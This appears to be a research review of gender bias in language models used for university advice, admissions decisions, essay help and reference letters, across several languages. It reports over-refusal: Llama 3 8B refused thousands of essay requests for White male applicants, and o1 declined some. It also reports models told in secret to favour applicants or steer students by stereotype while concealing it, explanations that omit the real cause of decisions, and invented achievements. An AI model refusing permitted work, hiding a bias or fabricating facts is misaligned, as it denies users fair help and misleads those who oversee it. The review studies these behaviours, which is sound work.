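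The difference between a 16-fold and a 25-fold gap is probably less certain than the published statistics imply. The analysis treats the 16 places in each ranking as separate observations, although moving one subject up always pushes another down. The 100 rankings in each group also came from one basic request, so they can't show what a differently worded request would produce.

### Names for students in Persian and English

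Persian pronouns don't show gender, so a Persian sentence about a student can leave the student's gender open. In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, Kalhor and Bahrak (2025) used this to test the association between gender and field in reverse, by giving a model a field of study and asking it to suggest a name for a person in that field. They tested 66 academic fields on four models: GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Qwen QwQ 32B. They ran each prompt 100 times, asking for Persian names in Persian and English names in English. Two name-recognition programs then classified the names as male or female.

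In Persian, most disciplines got mainly male names. Gemini suggested no women at all for engineering and technology or for business and economics. The English prompts produced more female names, especially with GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek R1. Kalhor and Bahrak conclude that gender disparities are greater in Persian. Yet they also report that three of the four models had more skewed results in English, by an index they define as

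skew = (1/N) × Σ |2pᵢ − 1|

where N is the number of fields and pᵢ is the share of female names in field i. A field with equal numbers of men and women adds 0 to the sum, and a field with only one gender adds 1.

Both findings can be true, because a model can name fewer women in Persian and still divide subjects more sharply by gender in English. Suppose it gives 30% female names for both engineering and education in Persian. The average is 30% and the skew is 0.4. In English it gives 10% for engineering and 90% for education, so the average is 50% but the skew is 0.8. The sharper division in English is probably the more worrying result for anyone concerned about steering.

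With 100 names per field, even a balanced model would score about 0.08 on this index by chance. Errors in classifying names add some uncertainty too. The two programs disagreed on 13% of the Persian names and 3% of the English ones.

The Persian study is evidence about associations rather than advice, because a model that usually gives engineers men's names may still recommend engineering to a woman. *EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) also tested associations, comparing the probabilities that 24 models assigned to masculine and feminine versions of the same sentences in 30 European languages. Of 16 common stereotypes, 13 appeared consistently, including that women are empathetic and men are leaders. Such widespread associations could influence advice in languages where nobody has tested it yet.

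### Comparing models with people

Comparing models with people who speak the same language makes a gap in that language easier to judge. Dai and colleagues gave the 12 scenes to 626 Chinese and Western adults, who guessed that the main character was a woman 55% of the time. The six models guessed this 91% of the time when they were not assigned a gender. This shows that the models exaggerated a stereotype.

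Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, made a rougher comparison across four languages. They told each of six models that it had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and asked it to fill in a 100-item personality questionnaire about that person. They then compared the gap between women and men in emotionality with the same gap in people's answers about themselves. Among people, women scored higher by 0.41 standard deviations in South Korea, 0.47 in Japan, 0.65 in Hong Kong and 0.98 in the United States. A model gap of 0.9 would therefore be close to the human gap in the United States but more than double the one in South Korea. When asked in Korean, Claude Opus 4.5 produced a gap of 2.04, about five times the South Korean figure.

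Choi and colleagues caution that a model's rating of a stranger differs from a person's description of themselves. A smaller spread in the model's answers could also inflate the comparison. If women and men differ by 0.3 points and people's answers have a standard deviation of 0.6, the gap is 0.5 standard deviations. If repeated answers from one model have a standard deviation of only 0.2, the same 0.3-point gap is 1.5 standard deviations.

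For university advice, a fairer baseline would come from human advisers who answer the same matched pairs in each language. A model that matched these advisers could still be unfair. If advisers in some country steered women away from engineering, the model would do so equally often.

### Building the test in each language

A researcher who wants to run Emma's and James's files in several languages must first decide how to signal gender, because some languages' grammar can reveal it even when the researcher wants to leave it out. Of the 30 languages that Rowe and colleagues studied, 20 mark gender on adjectives, nouns or verbs, six only on pronouns and four not at all. In Italian, "I gave up easily without a fight" reveals the speaker's gender, while "I started my own company when I was 18" doesn't. A neutral Italian request has to avoid sentences like the first, but could use "Non so quale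 corso scegliere" (I don't know which course to choose).

*Social Bias in Multilingual Language Models* (2025) notes that in languages without grammatical gender, the male and female versions of a test sentence can become identical. The simplest solution is a cue that every language can express, such as "I am a woman". Researchers can then separately test cues specific to one language, such as Italian word endings. If Italian students revealed their gender through endings and Korean students through names, any difference in the results might come from the cue instead of the language.

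Grammatical gender can also be mistaken for a stereotype. *Is She Even Relevant?* (2026) describes earlier work in which the gender bias measured in German came largely from grammatical marking. Rowe and colleagues note that models tend to prefer masculine forms, which are more common in their training data, and that the strength of this preference varies between languages. They therefore compare stereotypes about women with stereotypes about men within one language, so that a general preference for masculine forms affects both. For university advice, it makes sense to count the subjects the model recommends and ignore whether it uses the masculine or feminine word for "engineer".

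Translations need to be checked for tone as well as meaning. German has a formal and an informal "you", and a request that sounds relaxed in English may sound rude or childish in another language. Fluent speakers should read every version, and it helps to have two or three translations per language, just as an English test needs several wordings. Rowe and colleagues had professional translators check 100 machine-translated sentences in each language. The translators rated the sentences 90.8 out of 100 on average and agreed with 95.9% of the gender labels, though the Maltese sentences were noticeably worse.

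Even an accurate translation can describe an applicant who would seem out of place locally. Few schools in South Korea have a head girl, and a model may be unable to compare British grades with a Korean exam score. *Multilingual European Language Models* (2025) warns that automatic translation doesn't remove the cultural bias of the original material, and describes tests built from local exams as an alternative. Applicant profiles written for South Korea can show whether a gap exists in Korean, because the male and female versions still match each other. They are less useful for comparing the size of that gap with the one in English, because both the applicants and the language differ.

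It also matters which parts of the conversation change language. *Analysing Differences in Persuasive Language in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) kept the request in English and told GPT-5 mini to reply in one of 15 other languages. This avoids differences caused by translating the prompt, but few students write in English to get an answer in another language. A test of real advice should use the student's language throughout. Repeating the test with English requests can help show whether a difference comes from the language of the request or the language of the reply.

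Scores are hard to compare across languages because models use different parts of the scale in each one. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), models graded identical content from 1 to 5, and their average scores differed by about 0.4 to 0.5 points depending on the language. Hindi and Hebrew received some of the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. If a model adds the same amount to everyone's score in Hindi, that amount cancels out when the researcher subtracts the male score from the female one.

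Differences in how widely a model spreads its scores in each language don't cancel out in this way. If the scores run from 7 to 8 in German and from 4 to 10 in English, a gender gap of 0.2 points could reorder a German list of universities and barely affect an English one. Dividing each gap by the standard deviation of the no-gender scores in the same language makes the gaps comparable. Standardising the male and female scores separately would set both averages to zero and erase the gap. The results should also include the raw gap, since it is what the student sees.

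Each model's results need to be reported separately. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) covers four models that graded texts in 27 languages. Writing the grading instructions in the language of the text raised or lowered scores depending on the model, and averaging across the models hid this difference.

### Three separate questions

Asking whether the bias holds across languages can mean asking whether each language shows a gap, whether the gap favors the same gender in each, or whether its size differs. The Japanese résumé study by Hoffstedde and colleagues concerns whether a gap exists in one setting, while the gender figures from Liu and colleagues concern only differences between languages. Dai and colleagues' rankings are relevant to all three questions, for two languages and two models.

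Suppose a researcher tests 430 applicants in each of three languages, with scores out of 10 and a standard deviation of 0.74 for the paired differences. The results are invented:

| Language | Gap (female − male) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.20 | −0.27 to −0.13 |
| French | −0.05 | −0.12 to +0.02 |
| Korean | +0.15 | +0.08 to +0.22 |

The gap favours men in English and women in Korean, a difference that the average of −0.03 would hide. The French result is inconclusive.

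To find out whether the size differs, the researcher has to compare the gaps directly. It isn't enough that one is significant and the other isn't. If the English and French tests used different applicants, the standard error of the difference is

√(SE_English² + SE_French²) = √(0.036² + 0.036²) = 0.05

The English and French gaps differ by 0.15 points, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.25, so the difference seems real. If the French gap had been −0.12, it would have been significant on its own, but its difference of 0.08 from the English gap could have been due to chance.

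Using the same applicants in every language usually makes this comparison more precise. The researcher calculates each applicant's gap in English and in French, subtracts one from the other, and works out the standard error from those differences. An unusual file that widens the gap in both languages then adds little noise. Six languages make 15 pairs, so the researcher should choose the important ones beforehand or correct for all 15 comparisons.

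## Which applicants models admit

In published admission tests, models mostly favour women. Researchers have had models judge one application at a time, choose between two applicants, and write code to score applicants. None of these tests used real applications, and the models date from 2025 or earlier.

### Judging one application at a time

Arcuschin and colleagues based their 1,500 applications on a public dataset of college grades and scores on the SAT, an American admissions test. They told seven models to act as an admissions officer with 15 years' experience at a highly selective university, reason step by step and finish with "ADMIT" or "REJECT". Each model judged each version of an application once.

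The researchers had one model, o3, read 30 of the applications and list features that might sway a biased reader, rather than choosing gender as a topic in advance. A second model, GPT-4.1-mini, then rewrote the applications into pairs that differed in one of those features. The researchers compared the decisions with McNemar's test and reported only the features that had a significant effect and that a model rarely gave as a reason for its decision.

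They ran the same procedure on hiring and loan decisions. This table shows all the gender gaps they reported, in percentage points, and every one favours women. A range means that they tested gender in more than one way:

| Model | University admissions | Hiring | Loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 6.0 | 3.1–3.7 | 2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.3 | 2.9 | 2.7–2.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 2.6–2.7 | 2.8–3.0 | 1.5–1.7 |
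| Claude Sonnet 4 | None reported | 2.8–5.1 | None reported |
| Gemma 3 27B | None reported | 5.0 | Left out |
| Gemma 3 12B | None reported | Left out | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | Left out | Left out | 2.1 |

At a selective university, a 6-point gap can be large in relative terms. If QwQ-32B admitted 10% of men, it would admit 16% of women, making women 60% more likely to get in.

The table can't show that QwQ-32B is more biased than Gemini. QwQ-32B's confidence interval runs from 2.3 to 9.8 points, and Gemini's covers much of the same range. The two results also come from different sets of rewritten applications, although the paper puts them in the same row.

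Arcuschin and colleagues describe their hiring gaps as lower bounds because their strict statistical tests discard borderline effects. That makes sense for the number of biased models, but the reported size of each gap is probably too large, since a gap that chance has widened is more likely to pass a strict test. The same applies to the admissions gaps.

A university that asked a model for only a decision, without reasoning, might see larger gaps. Karvonen and Marks had earlier found gaps of 6 to 12 points with the same résumés, while Arcuschin and colleagues found gaps of 3 to 5. Arcuschin and colleagues think this difference fits with Karvonen and Marks's finding that step-by-step reasoning reduces bias.

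### A missing result is not equal treatment

"None reported" can mean that the researchers tested gender and found no significant effect, or that they never tested that version of gender on that model. "Left out" means that the model's output mentioned gender too often for the effect to count as unmentioned. Neither label shows that a model treats men and women alike, and all seven models favoured women in at least one of the three tasks.

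The tests could easily miss a gap of 2 or 3 points. Because the researchers were testing many features, they required much stronger evidence than the usual 5% level. They calculated that, at a typical threshold, 1,600 pairs would reliably reveal only gaps of about 4.6 points or more if the two decisions differed in a fifth of the pairs. So Claude Sonnet 4 could have a gap as large as GPT-4.1's that doesn't appear in the admissions column.

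In a separate loan test, Gemma 2 9B approved women 2.2 percentage points more often than men, with a p-value of 0.003. The researchers did not count this gap as significant because they had tested 281 features and so required stronger evidence for each one.

Grok's missing result has a different cause. The cutoff for leaving out an effect was a mention rate of 30%, and Grok mentioned gender as a factor in up to 33.3% of responses in one version of the admissions test and 30.8% in another. Both effects would have stayed in with a cutoff of 35%. The results table gives a third version the same label, but Grok's mention rate was only 20.3%, so that effect may really have been left out because it wasn't significant. The table doesn't show which gender Grok favoured in any of the three versions.

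The label for mentioned effects also covers features that the researchers dropped before comparing any pairs because a model already gave them as a reason in more than 30% of its ordinary responses. In admissions, this removed 62 to 69 of the 79 features, depending on the model. A feature with this label may therefore have had a large effect on decisions or none at all.

### Christopher and Christina Taylor

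One published pair shows how a model can justify opposite decisions about the same record. The applicant has a grade average of 4.00 and an SAT score of 1130, founded a computer science club, runs a lawn care business and wants to study entrepreneurship. One version calls the applicant Christopher Taylor and "he", and the other Christina Taylor and "she". Both the first name and the pronouns changed, although Arcuschin and colleagues write that only the pronouns did.

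Gemini 2.5 Flash rejected Christopher and admitted Christina. It called Christopher's SAT score a "significant hurdle". For Christina, it called the club and the business "exceptional" and suggested that the score might not fully reflect her academic potential.

Christopher's rejection looks reasonable on its own, because 1130 is a low score for a highly selective university. So does Christina's admission, since many admissions officers would overlook a weak test score in a student who had started a business. A reader would notice the problem only by comparing the two explanations. Gemini gave gender as a factor in 10.9% of the cases where the decision changed, so checking its explanations for mentions of gender would miss most of these cases.

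This pair alone is weak evidence of bias, though. By the estimate given earlier, Gemini admitted only the woman in about 132 pairs and only the man in about 76. If the 76 were due to chance variation between runs, chance would probably favour the woman about as often, so it could explain more than half of the pairs where, like Christina, only the woman was admitted. The evidence for bias is the imbalance across all 1,290 pairs.

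Running each version many times would show how often the model calls the SAT score a serious weakness. If it did so for 70% of Christophers and 50% of Christinas, the model would be applying a different standard to the same score, and a university would know which part of the assessment to examine.

A model's explanation can leave out gender even when the model isn't hiding anything, because the explanation is more generated text and needn't record how the model reached its decision. But models can also hide a bias when told to. Arcuschin and colleagues gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour certain loan applicants and never mention why. Their paired tests caught 34 of the 40 hidden biases and got the direction right every time. The tests missed the other six because the model checking the explanations was too quick to count something as a mention of the bias.

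GPT-5-mini, the model that checked the explanations, agreed with human readers on 84 of 100. It more often found a mention of gender where people saw none than missed one they saw, so when it finds that a model didn't give gender as a reason, it is probably right.

Training a model to reason at length doesn't seem to solve the problem. Chua and Evans found that such models acknowledged the influence of a planted hint 59% of the time, compared with 7% for ordinary models. But Arcuschin and colleagues found no such gap when they used the loan applications to compare QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with an ordinary model built on the same base. Each mentioned about 97% of the features that significantly affected its decisions and left three unmentioned. A planted hint is probably easier for a model to report than a preference it picked up in training.

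### Choosing between two applicants

In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 models to pick one of two people in 12 situations where being picked is good, such as getting a promotion, a mortgage or a place at an elite university. The publisher is the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank that takes a side in political arguments over diversity policies. Rozado has published the prompts and all the decisions, so readers can check the results.

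For the university, the models compared pairs of application letters written by ten of the 20 models. A header above each letter gave a name and a gender. The models saw each pair twice, with the male and female headers swapped the second time.

The models picked women in 56.4% of nearly 24,000 choices across the 12 situations. When Rozado removed the gender field and left only the names, women's share fell to 54.1%. This drop removed about a third of their lead over an even split, though Rozado calls it slight.

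The report shows the result for university admissions only as a bar in a chart, without a percentage in the text. According to the text, women had a significant advantage in every situation except two medical ones, choosing who gets an organ transplant and who gets treated first. Each situation had about 2,000 choices, so women had to be chosen at least about 52.3% of the time for the result to be significant after Rozado's correction for multiple tests. The admissions figure must therefore be at least that high, but it could be above or below the 56.4% average.

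The order of the applicants mattered slightly more than their gender. The models picked whoever came first 57.2% of the time. Because each pair put the woman first once and the man first once, the two averages are enough to work out how often women won from each position:

| Applicant listed first | Woman chosen | Man chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Woman | 63.6% | 36.4% |
| Man | 49.2% | 50.8% |

The models would admit the woman over the man nearly two-thirds of the time if a university always listed her first, and about half the time if it always listed him first. An auditor who tested only with the man listed first would conclude that the models had no gender preference. Shuffling the applicants removes the advantage of being first, but the models would still choose the woman 56.4% of the time.

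### Why rating applicants separately gives a different answer

The gender gap may be much smaller when a model rates people one at a time. In Rozado's hiring study, 22 models choosing between two CVs picked the woman 56.9% of the time, and the preference was significant for every model. When the same models scored the CVs individually from 1 to 10, women's average was only negligibly higher. The Manhattan Institute report cites this contrast but has no individual ratings of its own, so it may not hold for the university letters.

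The two results are compatible if gender works mainly as a tie-breaker. Suppose a model finds the two applicants equally strong in 12.8% of pairs and always picks the woman in those, but picks men and women equally often in the rest. Women would then win 56.4% of all choices. If the same model rated the tied applicants separately, it could give both an 8, and the ratings would show no gender gap.

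Three of the models that Arcuschin and colleagues tested admitted more women even though they judged applications one at a time, so the choice format can't be the whole explanation. A decision to admit or reject may reveal more than a score out of ten, because a slight preference can get a borderline applicant admitted.

This means a university's audit has to copy how the university uses the model. A test of individual scores would reveal little about a model that ranks applicants against each other for the last few places.

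### Models that write the scoring code

A university could also ask a model to write a program that scores applicants. In *FairCoder*, Du, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this with 320 university majors and 11 models, the most capable being GPT-4o. They showed each model an example program that gives applicants for an informatics degree points for things like grades, skills and a personal statement. Then they asked for a similar program for another major and listed gender among the applicant's information.

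A model could ignore gender or award points for it. The researchers used a keyword search to determine which it did, and the results matched human readers' judgments on 96% of a sample of 200 programs. In admissions, most models gave women more points than men. The researchers show this preference in a chart but don't give a figure for its size.

GPT-4o used gender in 37% of its admissions programs, compared with 4% of its hiring programs. It used race in about 1% of its admissions programs. Du and colleagues think models use gender so often in admissions to promote gender diversity.

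Their overall measure, FairScore, can make this look milder than it is:

FairScore = R + E − R × E

R is the share of programs that ignore gender. E is 1 if the points for gender split evenly between men and women, and 0 if they all go to one of them. GPT-4o's R was 0.63 and its FairScore was 0.90 out of 1. A model can score 0.90 even if it uses gender in 37% of its programs and gives about 80% of the points for gender to women. A preference for men also lowers FairScore as much as an equal preference for women, so the score doesn't show which gender a model favors.

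The example program gives 2 points for a grade average of at least 3.5 and 1 point for at least 3.0. If a model kept that scale and added even one point for being female, a woman with a 3.0 average would tie with a man with a 3.5.

There are good reasons to doubt that these results carry over to models that read applications. The request lists gender beside grades and skills, and the example program awards points for everything on its list, so a model that copies the pattern will award points for gender too. An admissions officer's prompt wouldn't normally lead a model to do that. The model here also writes a general rule without seeing any applicant, while for a model reading Emma's file, her gender is one small detail alongside her essay, her grades and the tractor.

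The bias is also much easier to find in code. Anyone can read a line that adds a point for women, and a university can delete it, but there is no such line behind the preference Gemini showed between Christopher and Christina. The coding test is still relevant to AI agents that write and run their own programs to sort applicants, because it's possible that nobody will look at the code.

### Did the test materials favour women?

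The gaps may exist because the female versions were better applications. GPT-4.1-mini rewrote the applications for Arcuschin and colleagues, and it could have made Christina's essay a little livelier than Christopher's without being asked to. The researchers had another model, GPT-5.2, check up to 100 pairs for each feature. A feature passed if at least 75% of those pairs had no other differences, or almost none, so up to a quarter could have had larger ones.

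For the hiring test, the researchers examined the gender pairs more closely and found that only names, pronouns and words such as "male" had changed. They don't describe a similar check of the gender pairs for admissions.

Another check, again with résumés, measured how much the rewriting affects the results. GPT-4.1-mini generated the pairs three times, and all of them were given to Gemma 3 12B with its randomness turned off. In one version of the gender test, the gaps always favoured women, but their size varied tenfold (2.0, 2.0 and 0.2 points) because of how GPT-4.1-mini happened to write the pairs. The exact figures for admissions, such as 4.3 or 2.7 points, may be similarly unstable.

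But flawed pairs are unlikely to explain why women were favored. Rozado changed only the headers, so the women's letters were no better than the men's, and women still came out ahead. Names can suggest age or class as well as gender, but adding an explicit gender field increased the women's share from 54.1% to 56.4%, which suggests that gender itself is at least part of the cause.

### Do models think women are more diligent?

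A model could have learned from its training text that girls work harder at school, and so favor a female applicant when the file contains little evidence of effort. This is plausible, but none of these studies tested it. A researcher could do so by adding the same strong evidence of hard work, such as a teacher's letter describing years of careful effort, to the male and female versions of a file. If the explanation is right, the gap should shrink.

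However, when Du and colleagues also asked models to invent people with particular personality traits, the models mostly chose men for leadership and rationality, and women for sympathy and gentleness. These associations ought to help male applicants, because selective American universities tend to value leadership.

A stereotype that girls are hard-working also can't easily explain the results for race. In the same admissions test, four of the seven models favoured applicants from ethnic minorities, by between 2.6 and 5.8 points.

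### Did training against discrimination go too far?

Developers train models not to disadvantage women and minorities, and Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that this training may have overcorrected. They say they have no direct evidence for this hypothesis, but it fits their results, because the unmentioned gender gaps all favoured women and the unmentioned racial gaps all favoured minorities, in models from several companies.

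Some models state a reason of this kind. When GPT models wrote hiring programs for jobs dominated by men, they explained that extra points for women would promote gender diversity. Grok wrote that an applicant whose name suggested she belonged to a minority "adds diversity value", although the prompt hadn't mentioned diversity. But a model could learn to give such reasons from ordinary text about American admissions, which often discusses diversity, and not necessarily from the developer's later training.

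Five of the seven models approved more loans for women, which articles about university diversity wouldn't obviously teach them to do. This makes a broader cause slightly more likely, either training against discrimination or something else in the text they learned from.

If models had learned to favour disadvantaged people in general, they should favour poorer applicants too. *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'* (Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues, 2025) found that four small models did favour applicants who were the first in their family to attend college or too poor to pay the application fee. But in the coding test, all 11 models gave more points to applicants whose parents had advanced degrees, and most favoured applicants from rich families. Training that concentrated on gender and race could explain the coding results, since it would not address other kinds of privilege. The tasks are so different,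 though, that the disagreement may have more to do with writing code than with training.

Rozado's results for bad outcomes fit this explanation less well. In 12 situations such as layoffs, evictions and deportations, the models picked the man 51.3% of the time, close to even. A model trained to protect women should have spared them more often. But the advantage of being listed first also mostly disappeared in these situations. Perhaps the files made it clearer who deserved the bad outcome, leaving fewer close calls in which gender or order could affect the choice.

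The most direct test would compare a model before and after the developer's later training. The closest comparison is between QwQ-32B and an ordinary model built on the same base model with different later training. In the loan test, only QwQ-32B had an unmentioned preference for women, of 2.2 points. This suggests that later training can affect the gap, but the evidence is weak. The ordinary model may also have had a gap, but one that was too small to detect or that it mentioned, and neither model was tested without any later training.

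Testing each academic subject separately would also help show whether models are correcting for an imbalance. If they are, they should favour women most in engineering and perhaps favour men in nursing. The applicants in the admissions test wanted to study various subjects, but the published gaps combine them. The researchers also compared the female versions only with the male ones, not with a version that left gender out, so it isn't clear whether Christina gained from being a woman or Christopher lost from being a man.

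## Help with application essays and reference letters

In an admission test, both versions of a file contain the same essay. In real life, a chatbot may have helped write the essay, and may have helped Emma differently from James. Gender can affect the text when a model drafts an essay, comments on a student's own draft or writes a reference for a teacher. An admissions officer who treats both applicants fairly would then still be comparing different texts, and a test that uses the same essay for both can't detect that difference.

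Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, ran an AI detector on nearly 7,500 applications to an American master's programme in public policy. In the 2025 cycle, 56% of applicants submitted at least one essay that was probably written mostly by AI, although the programme banned such essays. Essays improved after ChatGPT came out, yet in the 2023 and 2024 cycles the programme admitted AI users less often than similar applicants, by an estimated 1.5 percentage points per AI-written essay.

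### Essays about struggle

In *AI constructs gendered struggle narratives*, Fitzsimons, Gerber and Long (2025) asked GPT-4o and o1 for 160 college application essays. Their prompts described the student as male, female, transgender male, transgender female, genderqueer or nonbinary, or gave no gender. GPT-4o always wrote an essay, but o1 refused or offered coaching instead in 22 of 80 cases, leaving 138 essays. Three coders who hadn't seen the prompts classified the stories.

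Mentioning a transgender identity usually changed the essay's subject. Of the 30 essays for transgender students, 28 were about overcoming how society viewed or treated the writer, a subject that was rare in essays for students of unstated gender. It was somewhat more common in essays for girls than in those for boys, but the researchers don't report a significant difference. Essays for transgender and genderqueer students were also more likely to focus on helping the student's own community, as nine of the ten for genderqueer students did.

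The result about society's treatment is very unlikely to be due to chance (p is about 3 in a billion). The result about community is weaker, because its p-value of 0.002 wouldn't be significant after a Bonferroni correction for 90 tests (the researchers tested 18 essay features against five prompt features).

A transgender student who mentions their identity to a chatbot as background could therefore get an essay that reveals it to every university they apply to. The essay might also leave little room for what they wanted to write about, such as dance or the trombone.

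### 30,000 applicants and their AI doubles

Lee, Alvero and colleagues (2025), in *Poor Alignment and Steerability of Large Language Models*, took essays by 30,000 applicants to a selective American engineering college, nearly all of whom applied before ChatGPT existed, and kept 29,232 after dropping the shortest. Eight models then answered the same essay questions twice for each applicant, once with no personal details and once after being told the applicant's sex, race and location and whether their parents had degrees.

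Simple classifiers separated the AI essays from the human ones almost perfectly. Giving the models the applicants' demographics barely helped them write like the applicants. On a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, a model's essays with and without the demographics scored about 0.95 against each other, two human essays scored about 0.89, and an AI essay and a human essay scored about 0.86. The models mostly repeated the details they were given, as in an essay that began "Growing up in Lexington, South Carolina, with my Asian heritage".

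The gender differences were small. When given no demographics, most models wrote slightly more like the men than like the women, which may be because the prompt mentioned an engineering college. Stating the applicant's sex changed this only slightly.

Llama 3 8B was the exception because it refused 4,256 requests that described the applicant as White and male, typically replying that it was an AI and couldn't write essays. These were 21% of all the requests it received for male applicants. If men were as common among White applicants as in the whole pool, it refused nearly 60% of the requests for White men. Lee and colleagues suspect that an overly strict safeguard against bias caused the refusals.

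The models also made up achievements, unsurprisingly, since the prompts contained none. For one applicant, GPT-4o invented an internship, the presidency of an engineering club and a trip to Central America to build a water system. Models should invent less when a student supplies real achievements, but it's worth checking whether they embellish one gender's record more than the other's.

### Feedback on a student's draft

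Many students write their own essay and ask for comments. The most detailed test of whether gender affects such comments is *Marked Pedagogies*, by Tan, Phalen and Demszky (2026) at Stanford. It used 600 essays by eighth-graders, usually aged 13 or 14, about compulsory community service or a face-shaped landform on Mars. Because these were middle-school assignments, the results may not carry over to personal statements for university.

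Tan and colleagues had four models comment on each essay as English teachers, using one prompt that described the student as female, one that described the student as male and one that gave no gender. They conclude that girls received more praise and less constructive criticism. One comment to a girl read, "I love your confidence in expressing your opinion!" Boys were more often told to add evidence or explain their reasoning, which is more useful to someone about to revise.

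The measured effect was small. The researchers picked 20 words that were more typical of feedback to girls, including "love", "wonderful", "empathy" and "consider", and counted how often the models used them:

| Student in the prompt | Share of counted words on the list | Change from no stated gender |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 6.65% | +0.58 points |
| Not stated | 6.08% | – |
| Male | 5.73% | −0.35 points |

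The gap between girls and boys was 0.93 percentage points, or about one extra word per hundred counted. Labeling a student female had the smallest effect of the eight labels tested. Calling a student unmotivated raised the share of that label's typical words by 4.26 points. When only a name indicated gender or race, the effects were smaller and less consistent.

Even the gap of 0.93 points is probably a little too large, because the researchers counted the words in the same feedback they had used to choose them. The gap also does not measure praise directly. "Mindful" and "instead" are on the girls' list, while "good" and "interesting" were more common in feedback to boys. The claim about praise and criticism is based on reading the comments and interpreting the word lists, so it is plausible but has no effect size of its own.

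Newer models gave mixed results. In Du, Borchers and Cukurova's *Benchmarking Educational LLMs with Analytics* (2025), six models commented on another 600 student essays, labelled as written by John from a boys' school or Emily from a girls' school. The feedback differed significantly for GPT-5 mini, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3 8B, with effects of 0.20, 0.62 and 1.19 standard deviations, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or two DeepSeek models. The type of school changed along with the student's gender, so either could have caused the differences.

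These effect sizes measure how much the meaning of the feedback changed, not whether Emily's was worse. The researchers report that girls got more orders and boys more suggestions. But on their measure of supportive wording, GPT-4o mini's feedback scored 28.0 for boys, 27.1 for girls and 25.5 for Alex, a student of unstated gender at a mixed school. If that measure is right, Alex's feedback was less supportive than Emily's.

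### Does a biased assistant change what students write?

In *Contaminated Collaboration*, Hossain, Rabbi and colleagues (2026) tested whether students ignore biased suggestions from AI. They asked 123 university students to write a career plan for a fictional graduate. The researchers wrote four biographies, each in a male and a female version that differed only in name and pronouns, and gave each student one version of one biography. Some students worked without AI, and the rest used Llama 3.3 70B with one of two sets of hidden instructions.

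The biased instructions told the model to steer men towards typically male jobs and women towards typically female ones, without admitting it. The neutral instructions told it to rely on the person's experience and skills and to avoid stereotypes. Because the model was instructed either to discriminate or not to, the results don't show what an ordinary chatbot would do.

A classifier measured how many sentences in each plan were "agentic", meaning that they described achievement, independence or working towards a goal. The researchers also checked whether the recommended job matched the stereotype for the graduate's gender:

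| Help given to the student | Agentic sentences, female graduate | Agentic sentences, male graduate | Gap (female − male) | Stereotypical job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63% | 75% | −12 points | 45% |
| Neutral assistant | 64% | 68% | −3 points | 39% |
| Biased assistant | 48% | 72% | −24 points | 71% |

The bias carried over into the students' writing. Students who used the biased assistant wrote plans for women with significantly fewer agentic sentences than students in either of the other groups, while plans for men hardly changed. None of the 42 students who used the biased assistant reported noticing anything unusual.

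There is strong evidence that the biased assistant widened the gap relative to the neutral assistant, but weaker evidence that it did so relative to no AI. The gap was about 12 points wider than with no AI, but the 95% confidence interval, based on the published figures, runs from roughly −2 to 27. The effect on jobs is clearer, since the rise from 45% to 71% was significant.

Hossain and colleagues suggest that a well-configured assistant might even reduce stereotyping. That's possible, but the neutral group didn't differ significantly from the students who worked alone. The gap in the table also narrows mostly because plans for men were less agentic. Plans for women were almost unchanged, so the effect, if real, did little for them.

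Applicants know more about themselves than these students knew about a fictional graduate, and they care more about the result, so they may be quicker to object when an assistant leaves out their best achievement. But a teacher writing a reference for a pupil they barely know is in much the same position as these students.

### Reference letters

According to *More Women, Same Stereotypes* (2025), Wan and colleagues found in 2023 that ChatGPT and another model, Alpaca, tended to write letters calling women kind and men experts. In *Does ChatGPT Show Gender Bias When Drafting Letters of Recommendation* (2026), Mao, Glenn and colleagues found little of this pattern when they had ChatGPT-5.0 write 30 pairs of letters for applicants to orthopaedic surgery training. Both letters in a pair described the same relationship between applicant and referee, but the applicant was called Hannah in one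 and Eric in the other.

Hannah's letters averaged 310 words and Eric's 305. Words about leadership and ability made up 2.11% of her letters and 2.15% of his, and words about warmth made up 0.86% and 0.88%. None of these differences was significant. In a 300-word letter, the gap in leadership and ability words is about a tenth of a word.

Mao and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the letters contain systematic gender differences. Hannah's letters had significantly more personal pronouns, auxiliary verbs such as "can", and words about communication. But when the researchers repeated the test with an applicant called Alex and changed only the pronouns, all three differences disappeared, and the women's letters now had more words about helping others.

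Chance could easily produce this pattern. The researchers compared 30 measures in each run, excluding words that simply state gender, so one or two false positives per run would be expected. The smallest p-value was 0.003, which misses the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0017. The test was also too small to detect subtle differences reliably, so it is best read as ruling out a large gap in these kinds of words for this model and profession. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) likewise found no broad gender difference in the equivalent words in AI-written German résumés.

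However, word counts can miss a lot. "She led the team" and "She helped the man who led the team" both contain a leadership word, but only the first says that she led. A model could also invent a prize for Eric and none for Hannah without changing the totals much.

### A check for written help

Someone has to read the texts to find differences like these. This check works for drafts, feedback and references:

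1. Write down the facts about one applicant that the model may use, and make a female and a male version. For feedback, use the same draft essay in both.
2. Request the same help for each version in a fresh session. Then repeat the female request, to see how much the text changes when gender doesn't.
3. Replace names, pronouns and other gendered words in the results, as for a full application file, and shuffle the texts.
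4. Ask a reader who doesn't know which version is which to count the four things below.

| What to count | Example |
|---|---|
| Claims of ability | "The applicant can find a fault in any engine." |
| Claims of warmth | "The applicant is patient with younger pupils." |
| Invented facts | "The applicant rebuilt the gearbox," when the notes mention only a mended tractor |
| Corrections | "Explain how you found the fault." |

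The reader should count spelling corrections separately from corrections to the argument. Fewer corrections aren't necessarily better, because a student who hears only praise doesn't learn what to improve. The reader also needs the original notes to identify invented facts, and the gendered words should be removed from those notes too.

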